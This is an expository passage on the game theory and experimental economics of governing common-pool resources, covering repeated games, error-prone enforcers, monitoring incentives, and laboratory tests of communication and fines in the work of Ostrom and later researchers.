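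The temptation to break the limit also varies from year to year. Ostrom gives the example of an irrigator who can save a whole crop from drought by taking water out of turn. With a beta of 0.9, a user in the eight-user game would lose about 220 cents of future rent by breaking the limit. That loss is well above the usual gain of 62 cents, but it would not deter a user who could gain 300 cents in a dry year. After the drought, all eight would continue to overuse the resource, though they would all still prefer the limit.

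Shorter punishments are a partial answer. If beta is 0.9, four rounds of overuse cost an offender 76 cents, more than they gained from the breach, so the group can then return to the limit. Three rounds would cost just under 60 cents, slightly too little to deter the breach.

Punishment by overuse hurts everyone, however long it lasts. In each round, the seven innocent users together lose 171.5 cents, seven times what the offender loses. They would all be better off forgiving the breach at once, and if the offender expects that, the threat won't deter overuse. If the stock grows back slowly, the punishment also reduces next year's harvest, and if overuse pushes the stock below its minimum viable size, the fishery will collapse.

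### Newcomers

Restraint makes a resource more attractive to outsiders. While the eight users keep to 36 tokens in total, a ninth user could put in 18 tokens and earn 81 cents, twice what each member earned before, and each member's rent would fall by half. If all eight were overusing the resource, the newcomer would earn only 13 cents. Users who cannot keep others out are therefore conserving the resource partly for newcomers.

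An offender may also come back as a newcomer. Wolitzky discusses this problem in online markets, where a cheat can open an account under a new name, so a bad reputation can never leave him worse off than starting again would. One remedy is to give new members worse terms for a while, so that offenders have less to gain from starting over. A fishing cooperative could do the same by giving new boats a small share for their first few seasons, if it can keep outsiders out.

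### Permanent overuse is also an equilibrium

A high beta makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the others to put in 8 tokens every round, the best reply is 8, however much they all care about the future. The folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough and can see one another's actions, almost any division of the possible gains can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. These equilibria include the best limit, many looser ones, and arrangements in which one family takes far more than its neighbours.

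The theory therefore explains how a good arrangement can last, but not how users arrive at it. Wolitzky mentions the "missing choreographer" problem of who gets the players to coordinate on one equilibrium, and knows of no work on whether coordination is harder for larger groups in repeated games. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to Runge's assurance game, in which users need grounds for trusting one another.

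### When defection spoils the resource

In the models so far, users' actions in one round don't affect the resource in the next. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which they do. In its simplest model, two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other a benefit. The benefit is b1 if both cooperated in the previous round and a smaller b2 if either defected.

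Cooperation can be stable when both players use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating only if both made the same choice in the previous round. Suppose cooperating costs a player c = 1 and gives the other player a benefit of b1 = 2 if the resource is intact, or b2 = 1.2 if it is spoiled. A player who defects once saves the cost of 1. In the next round both defect, so the player gets 0 instead of 1. In the round after that both cooperate again, but the resource is spoiled, so the player gets 0.2 instead of 1. The player loses 1.8 in total, which is more than the 1 saved. In general, cooperation is stable if 2 × b1 − b2 is at least 2c. If the benefit were always 1.2, a defector would save 1 and lose only 0.2, so cooperation would not be stable.

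Hilbe and colleagues then simulated populations whose members tried out strategies and copied successful ones. With these payoffs, the populations moved towards full cooperation when the resource could change, but cooperated little when they played either version of the game on its own. In a four-player game, cooperation reached 90% when defection damaged the resource immediately, 77% when the damage was gradual, 68% when it was delayed and 15% when defection did no damage.

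Damage to the resource does not sustain restraint by itself. Cooperators still die out in one-round games if they do worse than defectors in every condition of the resource. Damage helps because it adds to the loss from other players' retaliation. Restraint is therefore less promising for resources that change slowly than for those that change quickly. In the fish war, catches stay above the managed level for two years after restraint breaks down, and a depleted stock cannot recover after one good round, as it does in the simplest model. People also rarely use win-stay, lose-shift in the laboratory, which casts some doubt on the strategy.

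### How people respond to the chance of another round

Laboratory experimenters create an uncertain future by having the game continue after each round with a known probability, which serves as beta. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers that used this method or, for comparison, one-round games. The data include 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in two-player prisoner's dilemmas.

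People responded strongly to the chance of another round only after practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first repeated game people play, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

The grim-trigger threshold also helped predict cooperation. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round where the chance of continuing was below the threshold, and 49% where it was above. But among the games above the threshold, cooperation ranged from very high to almost none. Much of this variation came from S, the payoff for cooperating alone, which does not affect the threshold. S matters to players who doubt their partner because it determines how much they lose if the partner defects. High cooperation was common only where cooperating was a good choice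 even for a player with serious doubts about their partner.

The evidence is mixed on whether a known end reduces cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games with a random end than in games of known length. Lugovskyy and colleagues made a similar comparison using contributions to a shared fund, which is closer to a commons. They found no overall difference, though contributions fell more sharply towards a known end.

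When people could see each other's choices, three strategies accounted for most of the play: always defecting, the grim trigger, and tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. Players became more forgiving when they received unreliable information about their partner. More elaborate strategies, which overlook a first offence or return to cooperation after punishing one, rose from about 15% of the total to 51%. Forgiveness is sensible in this setting because a player may wrongly believe that their partner defected.

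### No grim trigger in the field

The pooled prisoner's dilemma experiments all used pairs, so a player who retaliated against a defector could not harm an innocent third player. Ostrom and her colleagues coded field studies of fisheries and irrigation systems and found no case in which the users relied on a grim trigger.

The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a threat that always works is never carried out, and a visiting researcher would see only people keeping to the limit. A community that did carry it out might have ruined its resource before anyone came to study it. But mistakes and bad years happen everywhere, so if communities relied on the threat, some of the many cases studied should show signs of it. The users who organised themselves also had another method that researchers could see, which was to watch one another and penalise anyone who broke the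 rule, often lightly at first.

Ostrom thinks that people in the field often restrain themselves on the condition that others do too, in the spirit of "I will keep my commitment if you keep yours". She doesn't infer that the future is unimportant to them. In the eight-user game, a fine of just over 62 cents, if it were certain to be imposed, would deter the most profitable single breach without costing the other seven users their rent.

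One advantage of the grim trigger over a fine is that it needs no enforcer. Once users expect everyone else to overuse the resource, each overuses it out of self-interest. A fine requires somebody to watch the canal at night and then confront a neighbour. Because all the other users share the benefit, a selfish user would leave that job to someone else.

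## Who enforces a limit: the state, private owners or the users

Users who don't want to confront their neighbours may hope that an outsider will enforce the limit, and many writers on the commons thought that only an outsider could. Ophuls argued in 1973 that environmental problems "cannot be solved through cooperation" and that governments needed strong powers of coercion. Hardin wrote in 1978 that people in a crowded world must answer to a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful ruler. Robert Smith argued in 1981 that the only way to avoid the tragedy was to replace common property with private property.

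In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) answered supporters of state control and of private ownership with variations on the two-herder meadow game that change who enforces the grazing limit. In the original game, a herder gets 1 more by overgrazing whatever the neighbour does, so both overgraze and each gets 0 instead of 10.

### An authority that makes mistakes

Suppose an authority knows how many animals the meadow can feed, sees every animal and fines a herder 2 units for overgrazing. A herder who overgrazes alone now earns 9, less than the 10 from holding back. If the neighbour overgrazes, a herder loses 2 by doing the same and only 1 by holding back. Both herders therefore hold back and earn 10 each, and neither is fined.

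Real officials sometimes fine the wrong person. In Ostrom's example, the authority judges each herder correctly 70% of the time, so an overgrazer has a 0.7 chance of being fined and an obedient herder a 0.3 chance. An overgrazer therefore loses 1.4 to fines on average, and an obedient herder loses 0.6. The difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 that a herder gains by overgrazing, so both overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than they would have done with no regulation.

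| Enforcement | Both hold back | Holds back alone | Overgrazes alone | Both overgraze | Each herder ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | −1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 2, always correct | 10 | −1 | 9 | −2 | 10 |
| Fine of 2, correct 70% of the time | 9.4 | −1.6 | 9.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Fine of 3, correct 70% of the time | 9.1 | −1.9 | 8.9 | −2.1 | 9.1 |

How accurate the authority must be depends on y, the chance that an overgrazer is fined, and x, the chance that an obedient herder is fined. On average, a fine of 2 takes 2(y − x) more from an overgrazer than from an obedient herder, whatever the neighbour does. Herders hold back if this is more than the 1 they gain by overgrazing, so y − x must be more than 0.5. If the authority is equally accurate about both kinds of herder, x is 1 − y, and it has to be right more than 75% of the time.

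Herders hold back if F(y − x) is more than 1, where F is the size of the fine. This requires 67% accuracy with a fine of 3, 60% with a fine of 5 and 55% with a fine of 10. The herders therefore end up with −1.4 as much because the fine is small as because the officials are careless. Raising the fine from 2 to 3, with the same 70% accuracy, would leave each herder with 9.1.

Larger fines are hard on innocent herders, though. If the fine is 10 and the authority is only just accurate enough for the fine to work, an innocent herder loses 4.5 a season on average. With a fine of 21 and an accuracy of just over 52%, the average loss is 10, and the herders gain nothing from having a limit. A poor household also faces a risk that these averages don't show, because it may have to sell its herd to pay one large fine that it doesn't owe.

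Failing to catch an overgrazer and fining an innocent herder weaken the incentive to obey equally, but only wrongful fines reduce the earnings of herders who obey. If officials catch 60% of overgrazers and never fine anyone else, the gap between the two groups' chances of being fined is 0.6, a fine of 2 is enough, and each herder earns 10. If they catch every overgrazer but also fine 40% of the innocent, the gap is the same, but each herder earns only 9.2. Officials should therefore not fine a herder when they are in doubt, as long as the gap stays wide enough. If they fine people at random, the gap is zero and no fine is large enough. Bribery has a similar effect, since a herder who can escape a fine of 2 by paying an official 0.5 will overgraze.

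The figure of −1.4 makes failed regulation look worse for society than it is. The meadow earns nothing with or without the authority, and the herders' combined loss of 2.8 goes to the authority. But the game leaves out the cost of running the authority. Ostrom notes that the economists Dasgupta and Heal had repeatedly warned that such costs might decide which scheme was best, and that policy writers rarely listened. She thinks mistaken fines are more common than those writers assumed, but her 70% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real agency.

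### Dividing the meadow

Overgrazing in this game earns a herder 12 and causes 22 in damage. If each herder owned half the meadow, an overgrazer would bear all of that damage and lose 10. Owners have a reason to find out how many animals their land can feed, and no official needs to know. Enforcement is also simpler, because a cow on the wrong side of a fence is easier to spot than an extra cow in a mixed herd.

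The owners have to build the fence, maintain it and deal with trespassers. They need more fence when more people divide the land. A square meadow one kilometre across needs one kilometre of new fence for two owners and 18 kilometres for a hundred.

Patchy rain can be a bigger problem. Suppose a meadow can feed 100 animals every year, but most of the rain falls on one side, so one half can feed 80 and the other 20, and nobody knows in advance which. Two herders who share the meadow can keep 50 animals each. If they divide it and still keep 50 each, one has 30 animals too many, while grass for 30 goes uneaten on the other half. If each keeps only 20, which is always safe, the meadow feeds 40 animals instead of 100. The owners could sell each other fodder or insure each other, but *Reflections on the commons* points to the considerable cost of setting up a market or an insurance scheme, which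 herders on a shared meadow don't need.

Nobody can fence fish or flowing water, and the mathematician Colin Clark wrote in 1980 that individual property rights in sea fisheries were "virtually out of the question". A government can give people rights to catch a quantity of fish, to use certain gear, or to fish at a certain place and time. With any of these rights, somebody still has to decide how much people may take in total and check what they land.

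Giving the whole resource to one person or firm avoids the need to divide it, but the other users then lose their access or have to pay for it. An impatient owner may also run the resource down, as in the fish war. Private owners still rely on the state's courts and police to uphold their titles.

### A contract between the herders

In Ostrom's alternative, the herders negotiate before they put any animals on the meadow. They can agree on a limit and hire someone to enforce it, but a contract binds them only if both accept it. Without one, they play the original game and each get 0. If they share the grazing and the enforcer's fee equally, each gets 10 minus half the fee, so a fee of 4 leaves each with 8. They would refuse to pay a total fee of 20 or more.

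The enforcer could be a private arbitrator, as in many business contracts, or an employee of the group, like the referees that sports leagues hire. If several arbitrators compete for the work, the herders can choose the cheapest, and each arbitrator has a reason to be fair. Ostrom accepts that an arbitrator without competitors is no more trustworthy than a government bureau.

Ostrom also assumes that a herder would veto any unequal contract, which is doubtful. A selfish herder should accept an unfair contract that pays 3 if the alternative is 0, and a neighbour who can make a single final offer would know this. Ostrom first modelled the game with one herder proposing a contract and the other only accepting or refusing it, then switched to the symmetric version at the suggestion of the game theorist Franz Weissing. The equal split therefore depends on the herders having equal bargaining power,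 which a rich family and a poor one may not have.

Ostrom cites a paper by Okada and Kliemt in which any two or three players can sign a contract that an outsider enforces for free. Two players may use the enforcer, but three will not. The herders' game, in which each extra animal brings its owner 1, may explain why. Suppose there are three herders and each extra animal does damage of 2.5, which they share. If all three add an animal, each loses 1.5. If two sign a contract to hold back, they lose only 0.83 each, so they are better off signing even without the third. But the third then gains 0.17, more than the 0 that each would get if all three signed, so everyone would rather be the one left out.

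Requiring everyone's consent removes the temptation to refuse to sign and benefit from the others' restraint, because a herder who refuses knows that the others will overgraze too. But it also lets one person, such as an owner who keeps most of his cattle elsewhere and loses little when the common fails, block the agreement. The more users there are, the more likely one of them is to refuse.

A more basic weakness of Ostrom's comparison is that she assumes the state's enforcer makes mistakes and the herders' enforcer doesn't. If neither did, both arrangements would produce 10 minus the cost of enforcement. If the herders' enforcer were right only 70% of the time and charged a fine of 2, the herders would overgraze under their own contract, lose 1.4 each and have to pay the enforcer's fee as well.

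She replies that herders can refuse a bad contract, which they can't do with a bad regulation. If they expect the enforcer to be unreliable, they can demand a fine of 3 instead of 2, or stay at 0, so they should never do worse than with no regulation. She also argues that people who use the same meadow every year know roughly what it can feed and can see what their neighbours are doing. A government agency has to hire people to find this out and then check that they do their jobs.

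The right to refuse is an advantage, but it protects the herders only until they sign. Ostrom concedes that an enforcer may promise more than they can deliver, and that the herders may misjudge the meadow or stop monitoring it properly. How much users know also depends on the resource. Farmers cannot see an aquifer the way herders can see grass, and *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* says that working out an aquifer's structure may take costly research by geologists and engineers. The case for leaving enforcement to users is much weaker where they know little more than officials do.

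The contract game also relies on the state, since the herders may need a court to enforce what they signed. Ostrom saw this as a separate job from regulating the meadow and thought it was overlooked. She recalls telling American aid officials that effective courts could help people organise their own development. The officials were stunned into silence, and one said she had never heard such advice in two decades of development work.

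### Why would anyone do the watching?

Many groups have no hired enforcer, and their members watch one another. Suppose that in the eight-user game, seven users keep to 4.5 tokens each and the eighth puts in 20.25. The cheat gains 62 cents, and each of the others loses about 18. If catching the cheat takes 30 cents' worth of one user's time, the seven together would gain 124 cents by preventing the breach, but each would save only about 18, so each hopes that another will do it.

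When users enforce a limit themselves, each can leave the punishing to others, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. The political theorist Jon Elster described it using a trade union whose members might shun workers who refuse to join. Shunning is unpleasant for those who do it, but everybody benefits. The union could punish members who fail to shun, but somebody would have to do that too. Users could instead retaliate by overusing the resource themselves, as under the grim trigger, but FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* describes the narrow range of punishments this allows as a serious problem.

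Writing the rules is also work that benefits everybody, as the political scientist Robert Bates pointed out in 1988. If nobody monitors compliance, promises to obey are worthless, so nobody has a reason to propose rules. Some groups do govern themselves, although this reasoning implies that none would.

Weissing and Ostrom modelled the problem for irrigation in a 1990 paper. *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* describes their game, in which irrigators choose whether to steal water and whether to watch for others stealing it. The game has no single equilibrium. The amount of stealing and watching depends on the number of irrigators, the gain from stealing, the fine, the cost of watching and the reward for catching a thief.

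A simpler made-up game with two farmers shows how some of these factors work. One farmer is finishing a turn at the canal and can gain 6 by leaving the gate open too long. The next farmer in line can stay at home or give up 1 to go and watch. If the watcher catches a theft, the thief loses the water and is fined 18, and the watcher gains 5 from the recovered water and a small reward.

Neither farmer can settle on one choice, because if the first never stole, the second would stop watching, and the first would then gain by stealing. In equilibrium, each mixes the two choices in proportions that leave the other indifferent. The first farmer steals 20% of the time, because a 20% chance of gaining 5 just covers the second's cost of watching. The second watches 25% of the time, because the expected gain from stealing unwatched (6 × 0.75) then equals the expected loss from stealing while watched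 (18 × 0.25).

If the fine in this game were tripled to 54, the second farmer would watch only 10% of the time, and the first would still steal 20% of the time. Doubling the watcher's gain to 10 would halve stealing to 10%, and cutting the cost of watching to 0.1 would reduce it to 2%. A group that wants less stealing should therefore lower the cost of watching or increase the watcher's gain, though a larger fine does reduce the time spent watching.

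If the stolen water came out of everybody's share, eight farmers would split the gain of 5 from catching a thief. Each would get about 0.6, too little to justify watching, so nobody would watch and everybody would steal. When farmers take turns, the loss falls on the next one in line, who then has a reason to prevent it.

### What rewards a watcher in the field

Ostrom found that farmers in long-lasting irrigation systems enforce water turns by watching each other. The next farmer is often already waiting at the gate because he wants his water as early as possible, so watching takes almost no extra effort. His presence stops the first farmer from finishing late, and the first farmer's presence stops him from starting early. In Alanya, a fishing port in Turkey, boats take turns at the best sites, and anyone who fishes out of turn is likely to meet the boat whose turn it is.

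Where watching takes more work, some communities pay guards to do it. Guards on Spanish irrigation canals kept part of the fines, and those who patrolled Japanese common forests kept the rice wine (sake) that offenders had to give up. In some other systems, guards receive a share of the harvest. A guard who lives on fines earns nothing when everyone obeys and so has a reason to invent offences, while one who receives a share of the crop does best when the water arrives on time.

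A watcher may also earn respect and learn whether others are obeying. A farmer who is willing to obey as long as most others do needs to know this. Ostrom calls this information a private benefit that earlier theory had overlooked, since even a watcher who catches nobody learns that obeying is safe. The information is probably the weakest of her answers, because she also says that everyone will hear about an offence, so a farmer who stays at home may learn almost as much as one who goes out.

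Some people punish cheats because they resent them. In a model from the National Academies book, users who care about fairness can restrain selfish users if they can penalise them informally. This turns the commons into a coordination game much like Runge's assurance game. According to *Guards and Vigilantes*, Sethi and Somanathan (1996) used an evolutionary model to explain how norms against overuse could emerge. Whether they do largely depends on whether the penalty exceeds the gain from overuse and whether there are few cheats for each person willing to punish them. A group that begins with many cheats and few punishers therefore has too few people to establish the norm.

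### Who guards the guards?

A guard may take bribes or stay at home, so a group that pays one must also keep the guard honest. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, argue that guards can still solve the original problem if keeping them honest is easier than protecting the resource directly. Their main example is the Japanese forests. Dozens of villagers could sneak into a forest unseen, but the village had only a few guards, called detectives, and people could easily notice if one of them abused the job. A reputation for honesty mattered enough to make the detectives behave, though it was too weak an incentive to protect the trees directly.

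The mathematical model has two kinds of encounter. In one, a person meets a stranger who decides whether to trust them. The person gains 2 if trusted, but repaying the trust costs them something. In the other, the person can pay a smaller amount towards an institution that watches for cheats and fines them. Either payment brings the person only a better reputation, which makes the next stranger more likely to trust them.

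Suppose that repaying trust lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, that other people see it a quarter of the time, and that half of all encounters are with strangers. In the model, reputations depend only on the previous round, so repaying is worth at most 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 in later trust. This is less than the 0.5 they give up, so even very patient people cheat. Contributing to the institution lowers the payoff by only a third as much, about 0.17, and others see it three times as often, so it is worth up to 0.75. Anyone with a discount factor above about a quarter will contribute.

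If the institution turns each unit it receives into three units of incentives, split equally between fines and monitoring, it can change the first decision too. When nearly everyone contributes, the fine for cheating is about 0.25 and the chance of being seen rises from a quarter to three-quarters. Repaying trust is then worthwhile for anyone with a discount factor above about 0.4. Lie-Panis and colleagues also tried an institution that produced only a third of a unit per unit received, and it made little difference.

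If every guard needs another guard, the chain could be endless. One answer is that each guard is easier to watch than the one before. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* applies this to aviation, where supervisors check thousands of mechanics whom passengers never see, and the chain ends with a few public officials whose failures make the news.

The model leaves out some of the reasons real guards are hard to control. People in it differ only in how patient they are, and nobody can use the institution to enrich themselves or harm a rival. The strangers in the model don't use a shared resource, so applying it to forests is an analogy. Even in the model, the institution fails when most people are impatient, and wastes money when they are so patient that they would cooperate without it. Lie-Panis and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 societies in which institutions were better where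 people were more honest without any enforcement. This fits the model, but good institutions may also make people more honest.

If reputation can motivate guards, it may also make some punishment unnecessary. In a model by Pal and Hilbe (2022, *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*), people gain a reputation for how they reward others, which encourages both cooperation and the rewarding of cooperators. Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016, *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*) ran cooperation games in a foraging society. Cooperation rose whether players could punish those who didn't cooperate, build a good image or do both, but average earnings rose significantly only when players' image was at stake and nobody could punish.

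## Experiments with talk, fines and imposed rules

Selfish users would not keep an unenforced promise or pay to punish someone who broke one. Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested both predictions at Indiana University with the eight-user resource, where a group earns the most rent by investing 36 tokens in total, but the equilibrium is 64. Other researchers have since run similar games with students, forest users and fishers. Their findings agree much more closely on talk than on fines.

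### Playing in silence

Each session had 20 to 30 rounds and lasted no more than two hours. Players sat at computer terminals and could not speak to each other. After every round they learned the group's total, but not how much each player had put in. Ostrom (1999) reports in *Tragedies of the Commons* that groups whose players had 10 tokens each earned 37% of the best rent, close to the 40% earned at equilibrium. Groups whose players had 25 tokens each earned −3%, slightly less than they would have earned by putting nothing into the resource. A group that put in the same total every round would have to put in more than 72 tokens per round to do that badly.

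Actual totals fluctuated because players put in more until the return dropped sharply, cut back, and then put in more again once it recovered. These swings also waste rent. If the total alternates between 54 and 74 tokens, the average is still 64, but the group earns 103 cents a round instead of 128.

Ostrom knew of no explanation in game theory for the swings, or for the gap between the 10-token and 25-token groups. In 1997 Deadman programmed artificial players with simple rules of thumb like those people seemed to use, and these players reproduced both. The gap may be partly due to how large a mistake each version allows. Eight players with 10 tokens each can put in at most 80, which loses the group $1.60 in a round. With 25 tokens each they can put in 200, which loses $64.

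Groups in commons games tend to start out doing worse than the equilibrium and slowly approach it, whereas contributions to a shared fund start out high and then decline. Simple kindness therefore can't explain both patterns.

### Why theory gives talk no effect

A player who expects the other seven to keep to 4.5 tokens each still earns the most by putting in far more. Every player therefore wants to persuade the others to hold back and then take more, and since they all know this, none should believe the others.

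Talk can help players in an assurance game settle on the better of two equilibria. The one-round eight-user game has only one equilibrium, so its players have no better one to settle on.

Repetition does not help selfish players here either. They know the session will soon end, so they have no reason to hold back in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Fines fail for the same reason. A player who pays to fine somebody in the last round gains nothing by it, so nobody would do it, and threats to fine in earlier rounds are not credible. Selfish players could meet and agree on a scale of fines, but none of them would impose one.

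### Meetings before every round

After ten silent rounds, the experimenters told some groups that they could meet face to face before each remaining round. The players talked, went back to their terminals and made their decisions in private. Groups whose players had 10 tokens each then earned close to 100% of the maximum possible rent, and players put in more than they had agreed on only 19 of 368 occasions, or 5%. Groups whose players had 25 tokens each rose from just below zero to an average of 62%, though results varied considerably between groups, and 13% of decisions broke the agreement.

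Cheating was more common in the 25-token groups, and each act could do more harm. If one player with 10 tokens puts them all in while the others keep to 4.5, the group still earns 98% of the best possible rent. If one player with 25 tokens makes the most profitable breach, the group earns 81%.

The players worked out together which total investment would pay best and how to share it. When the next total was too high, they scolded the culprit. Ostrom and her colleagues write that a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often brought the total back down. Nobody could identify the cheat, so the cheat's reputation was not at risk. The cheat may have cut back out of guilt, or out of fear that the agreement would collapse if the cheating went on.

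### Paying to fine somebody

The experimenters tested fines only in the 25-token version, because more players cheated in it. Players in these groups could see from the start what each person had put in. After ten rounds, they could also pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Selfish players would never pay the fee, but real players often did, especially when the fee was low or the fine was large. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but some players who had been fined then fined the lightest users, whom they suspected of having fined them. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge".

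In another version, players who had already played the silent game and the game with fines came back and held a meeting. They could agree on how much to put in, whether to have fines, and how large the fines and fees should be. Four of the six groups adopted an agreement with fines, which ranged from 10 cents to a dollar. These groups earned 93% of the maximum rent and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. After subtracting the cost of the fines, they kept about 90%, the best result in any of Ostrom and colleagues' treatments with fines.

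| What the players could do | Share of best rent, 10 tokens each | Share of best rent, 25 tokens each | After fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% | – |
| Meet before every round | Close to 100% | 62% | – |
| Fine each other | – | 39% | Gain wiped out |
| Meet once, then use the experimenters' fines | – | 85% | 69% |
| Meet once and adopt their own limit and fines | – | 93% | About 90% |
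| Meet once but adopt no such agreement | – | 56% | – |

The last two rows cover only six groups, and each group's own choice about fines determined its row. Groups that can agree on fines in one meeting might have cooperated anyway. They had also played before, perhaps more than the groups using the experimenters' fines. The two groups that did not agree on fines put in more than their target 42% of the time. This roughly indicates what a single meeting achieves without fines, though groups that fail to agree probably cooperate less than average.

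### Five players and a screen of tokens

In the Indiana experiments, the resource refilled before every round, and players made one decision at a time. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, *Science*, 2010) used something closer to a video game. Five players moved figures around a grid of 841 cells and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. An empty cell was more likely to grow a new token if its neighbours had tokens, and a grid with no tokens stayed empty. Each period lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens. A group that collected everything at once would get little more than 210 tokens, while one that let the tokens grow and harvested them near the end could get about 665.

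The experiment had 165 participants in 33 groups. Each group played three periods with talk, fines or both, and three with neither, in an order that varied between groups. Players talked by typing messages to each other before a period began. At any point in a period, a player could fine another by giving up one token to take two from them.

Groups that began without talk or fines harvested everything on the screen in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Once they could talk, they harvested more slowly and earned significantly more. Many agreed to wait a set time before harvesting. When groups that had started with talk could no longer talk, their earnings did not fall significantly.

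Fines without talk reduced the number of tokens that groups collected, even before subtracting the tokens that the fines destroyed. That loss was tiny, since players imposed about three fines per period and each destroyed three tokens. In the Indiana experiments, fines had at least increased the resource's yield.

One reason may be that a fine of two tokens was too small. Five players who empty the screen in 90 seconds each collect about one token every two seconds, so a player could earn the fine back in about four seconds. Retaliation may be another reason. Fined players retaliated 13% of the time when the group couldn't talk and 9% when it could. When the group couldn't talk, fear of retaliation was an important reason players gave for not fining anyone.

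Groups that could both talk and impose fines in the first three periods earned less once they lost both options, unlike groups that could only talk. The decline occurred among groups that had used the fines. Janssen and his co-authors conclude that fining weakened the agreements. Another possibility is that groups with more cheats fined more and would have stopped cooperating anyway.

### When fines cost more than they save

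*Covenants with and without a Sword*, by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, takes its title from Hobbes's line that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Cason and Gangadharan (2016) replied with *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, which reports an experiment where players could fine each other. In the game, as in a fishery, the benefit of each further unit of restraint was not constant. Fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not the players could talk. Talk was significantly more effective than fines, and Cason and Gangadharan judged punishment unnecessary where people could talk.

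Many earlier successes with fines came from a simpler game, in which each dollar paid into a shared fund always does the same amount of good. The group does best when everyone contributes everything, so anyone can see who falls short. In the eight-user game, the group does best when each player takes 4.5 tokens, and the amount a selfish player would take depends on what the others take. Players who can't talk may not agree on who deserves a fine.

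A fine can raise the value of the harvest and still leave the group poorer. In the eight-user game, the most profitable breach costs the group 62 cents in total. If a neighbour pays 20 cents to fine the cheat 80, the group loses a further 100 cents, because both sums go back to the experimenter. The group recovers this loss only if the fine prevents at least two more breaches. If three neighbours fine the same cheat, the fines must prevent at least five.

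Laboratory experiments exaggerate this cost. A village that fines a member can spend the money on its guards or its canal, so the group loses only the watcher's time and any goodwill the fine destroys. With the same prices, the monetary loss would be 20 cents instead of 100. But villagers who quarrel may also stop helping each other in other matters, while laboratory players have no such ties.

In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) had students in groups of four divide 10 experimental dollars a round between themselves and a shared fund. Each dollar in the fund paid 40 cents to every member, so giving one cost the giver 60 cents and earned the other three $1.20 between them. Players could also pay 25 cents to take a dollar from someone else. About a fifth of the money spent on fines went toward fining people who had given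 more than the average, and this made them less inclined to give. Fines raised contributions but not earnings. Face-to-face talk raised both, and adding fines to it made no significant difference.

Fines can have very different effects in different settings. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of shared-fund games, such as their length, and tested 360 combinations with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a loss of 44% to a gain of 43%. Whether players could talk mattered three times as much as any other feature in accounting for that range. Punishment was more useful in longer games, by an amount that depended on whether players could talk.

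The conflicting results on fines could all be correct, since a fine that is profitable under other conditions can easily waste money in a short game with small groups and no talk. Evidence from shared-fund games doesn't automatically apply to a fishery, because nobody can do harm by giving too much to a shared fund, whereas users of a fishery can hold back more than is best for the group.

### What talk does

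In theory, talk should have no effect on cooperation, but experimenters have found nothing that increases it more reliably. In *Science paper* (2010), a blog post about the token experiment, Janssen wrote that he and his colleagues were not sure exactly why. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) lists five explanations, which may all be true at once. People who talk may come to feel like a group, understand the game better, learn who is cooperative, commit themselves to a plan, or set up norms and remind each other of them.

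Better understanding must matter in the token game, where players have to discover that waiting earns them more. In one version, five groups collected an average of 271 tokens per period in silence and 480 once they could talk, reaching 520 by the last period. But better understanding can't fully explain the effect of talking, because the Indiana players had tables showing what every combination of choices would earn and still overused the resource until they could talk.

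Earnings stayed up after the token groups stopped talking, which is easier to explain by group feeling or better understanding than by a need for constant reminders. But the 25-token players at Indiana kept breaking their agreements and needed more discussion to bring the total back down.

Some of Bochet's groups could communicate only by announcing how much they might give and revising the figure in response to each other, and this had almost no net effect. Once they also had fines, groups that typed ordinary sentences in a chat room, without seeing or hearing each other, did nearly as well as groups that met in person. People seem to need words to argue for a plan, promise to keep it and complain when somebody doesn't.

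In most of these experiments players give up nothing to talk, whereas farmers who attend a meeting lose an afternoon's work. In 2014 Janssen and his colleagues tested a mild version of this loss by letting players type messages only during the harvest, when they could have been collecting tokens. Talk still raised earnings in every version, but significantly less than when players had four minutes set aside for it beforehand. Hiding the more distant parts of the screen made no significant difference.

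### Does it matter who chose the rule?

The Indiana groups that wrote their own rules had high earnings, which suggests that people obey a rule more readily if they chose it. In 2005, Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in a shared-fund game where four players could pay to vote on adding fines or rewards. Groups contributed more under rules they had voted for than under identical rules the experimenter imposed.

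Bischoff got the opposite result in 2007. Groups fishing from an imaginary lake either had a fixed number of patrols or voted on the number at the start, and the voters earned significantly less. He thought they had voted badly because they had not yet played the game. The Indiana players who did well with their own fines had played it many times.

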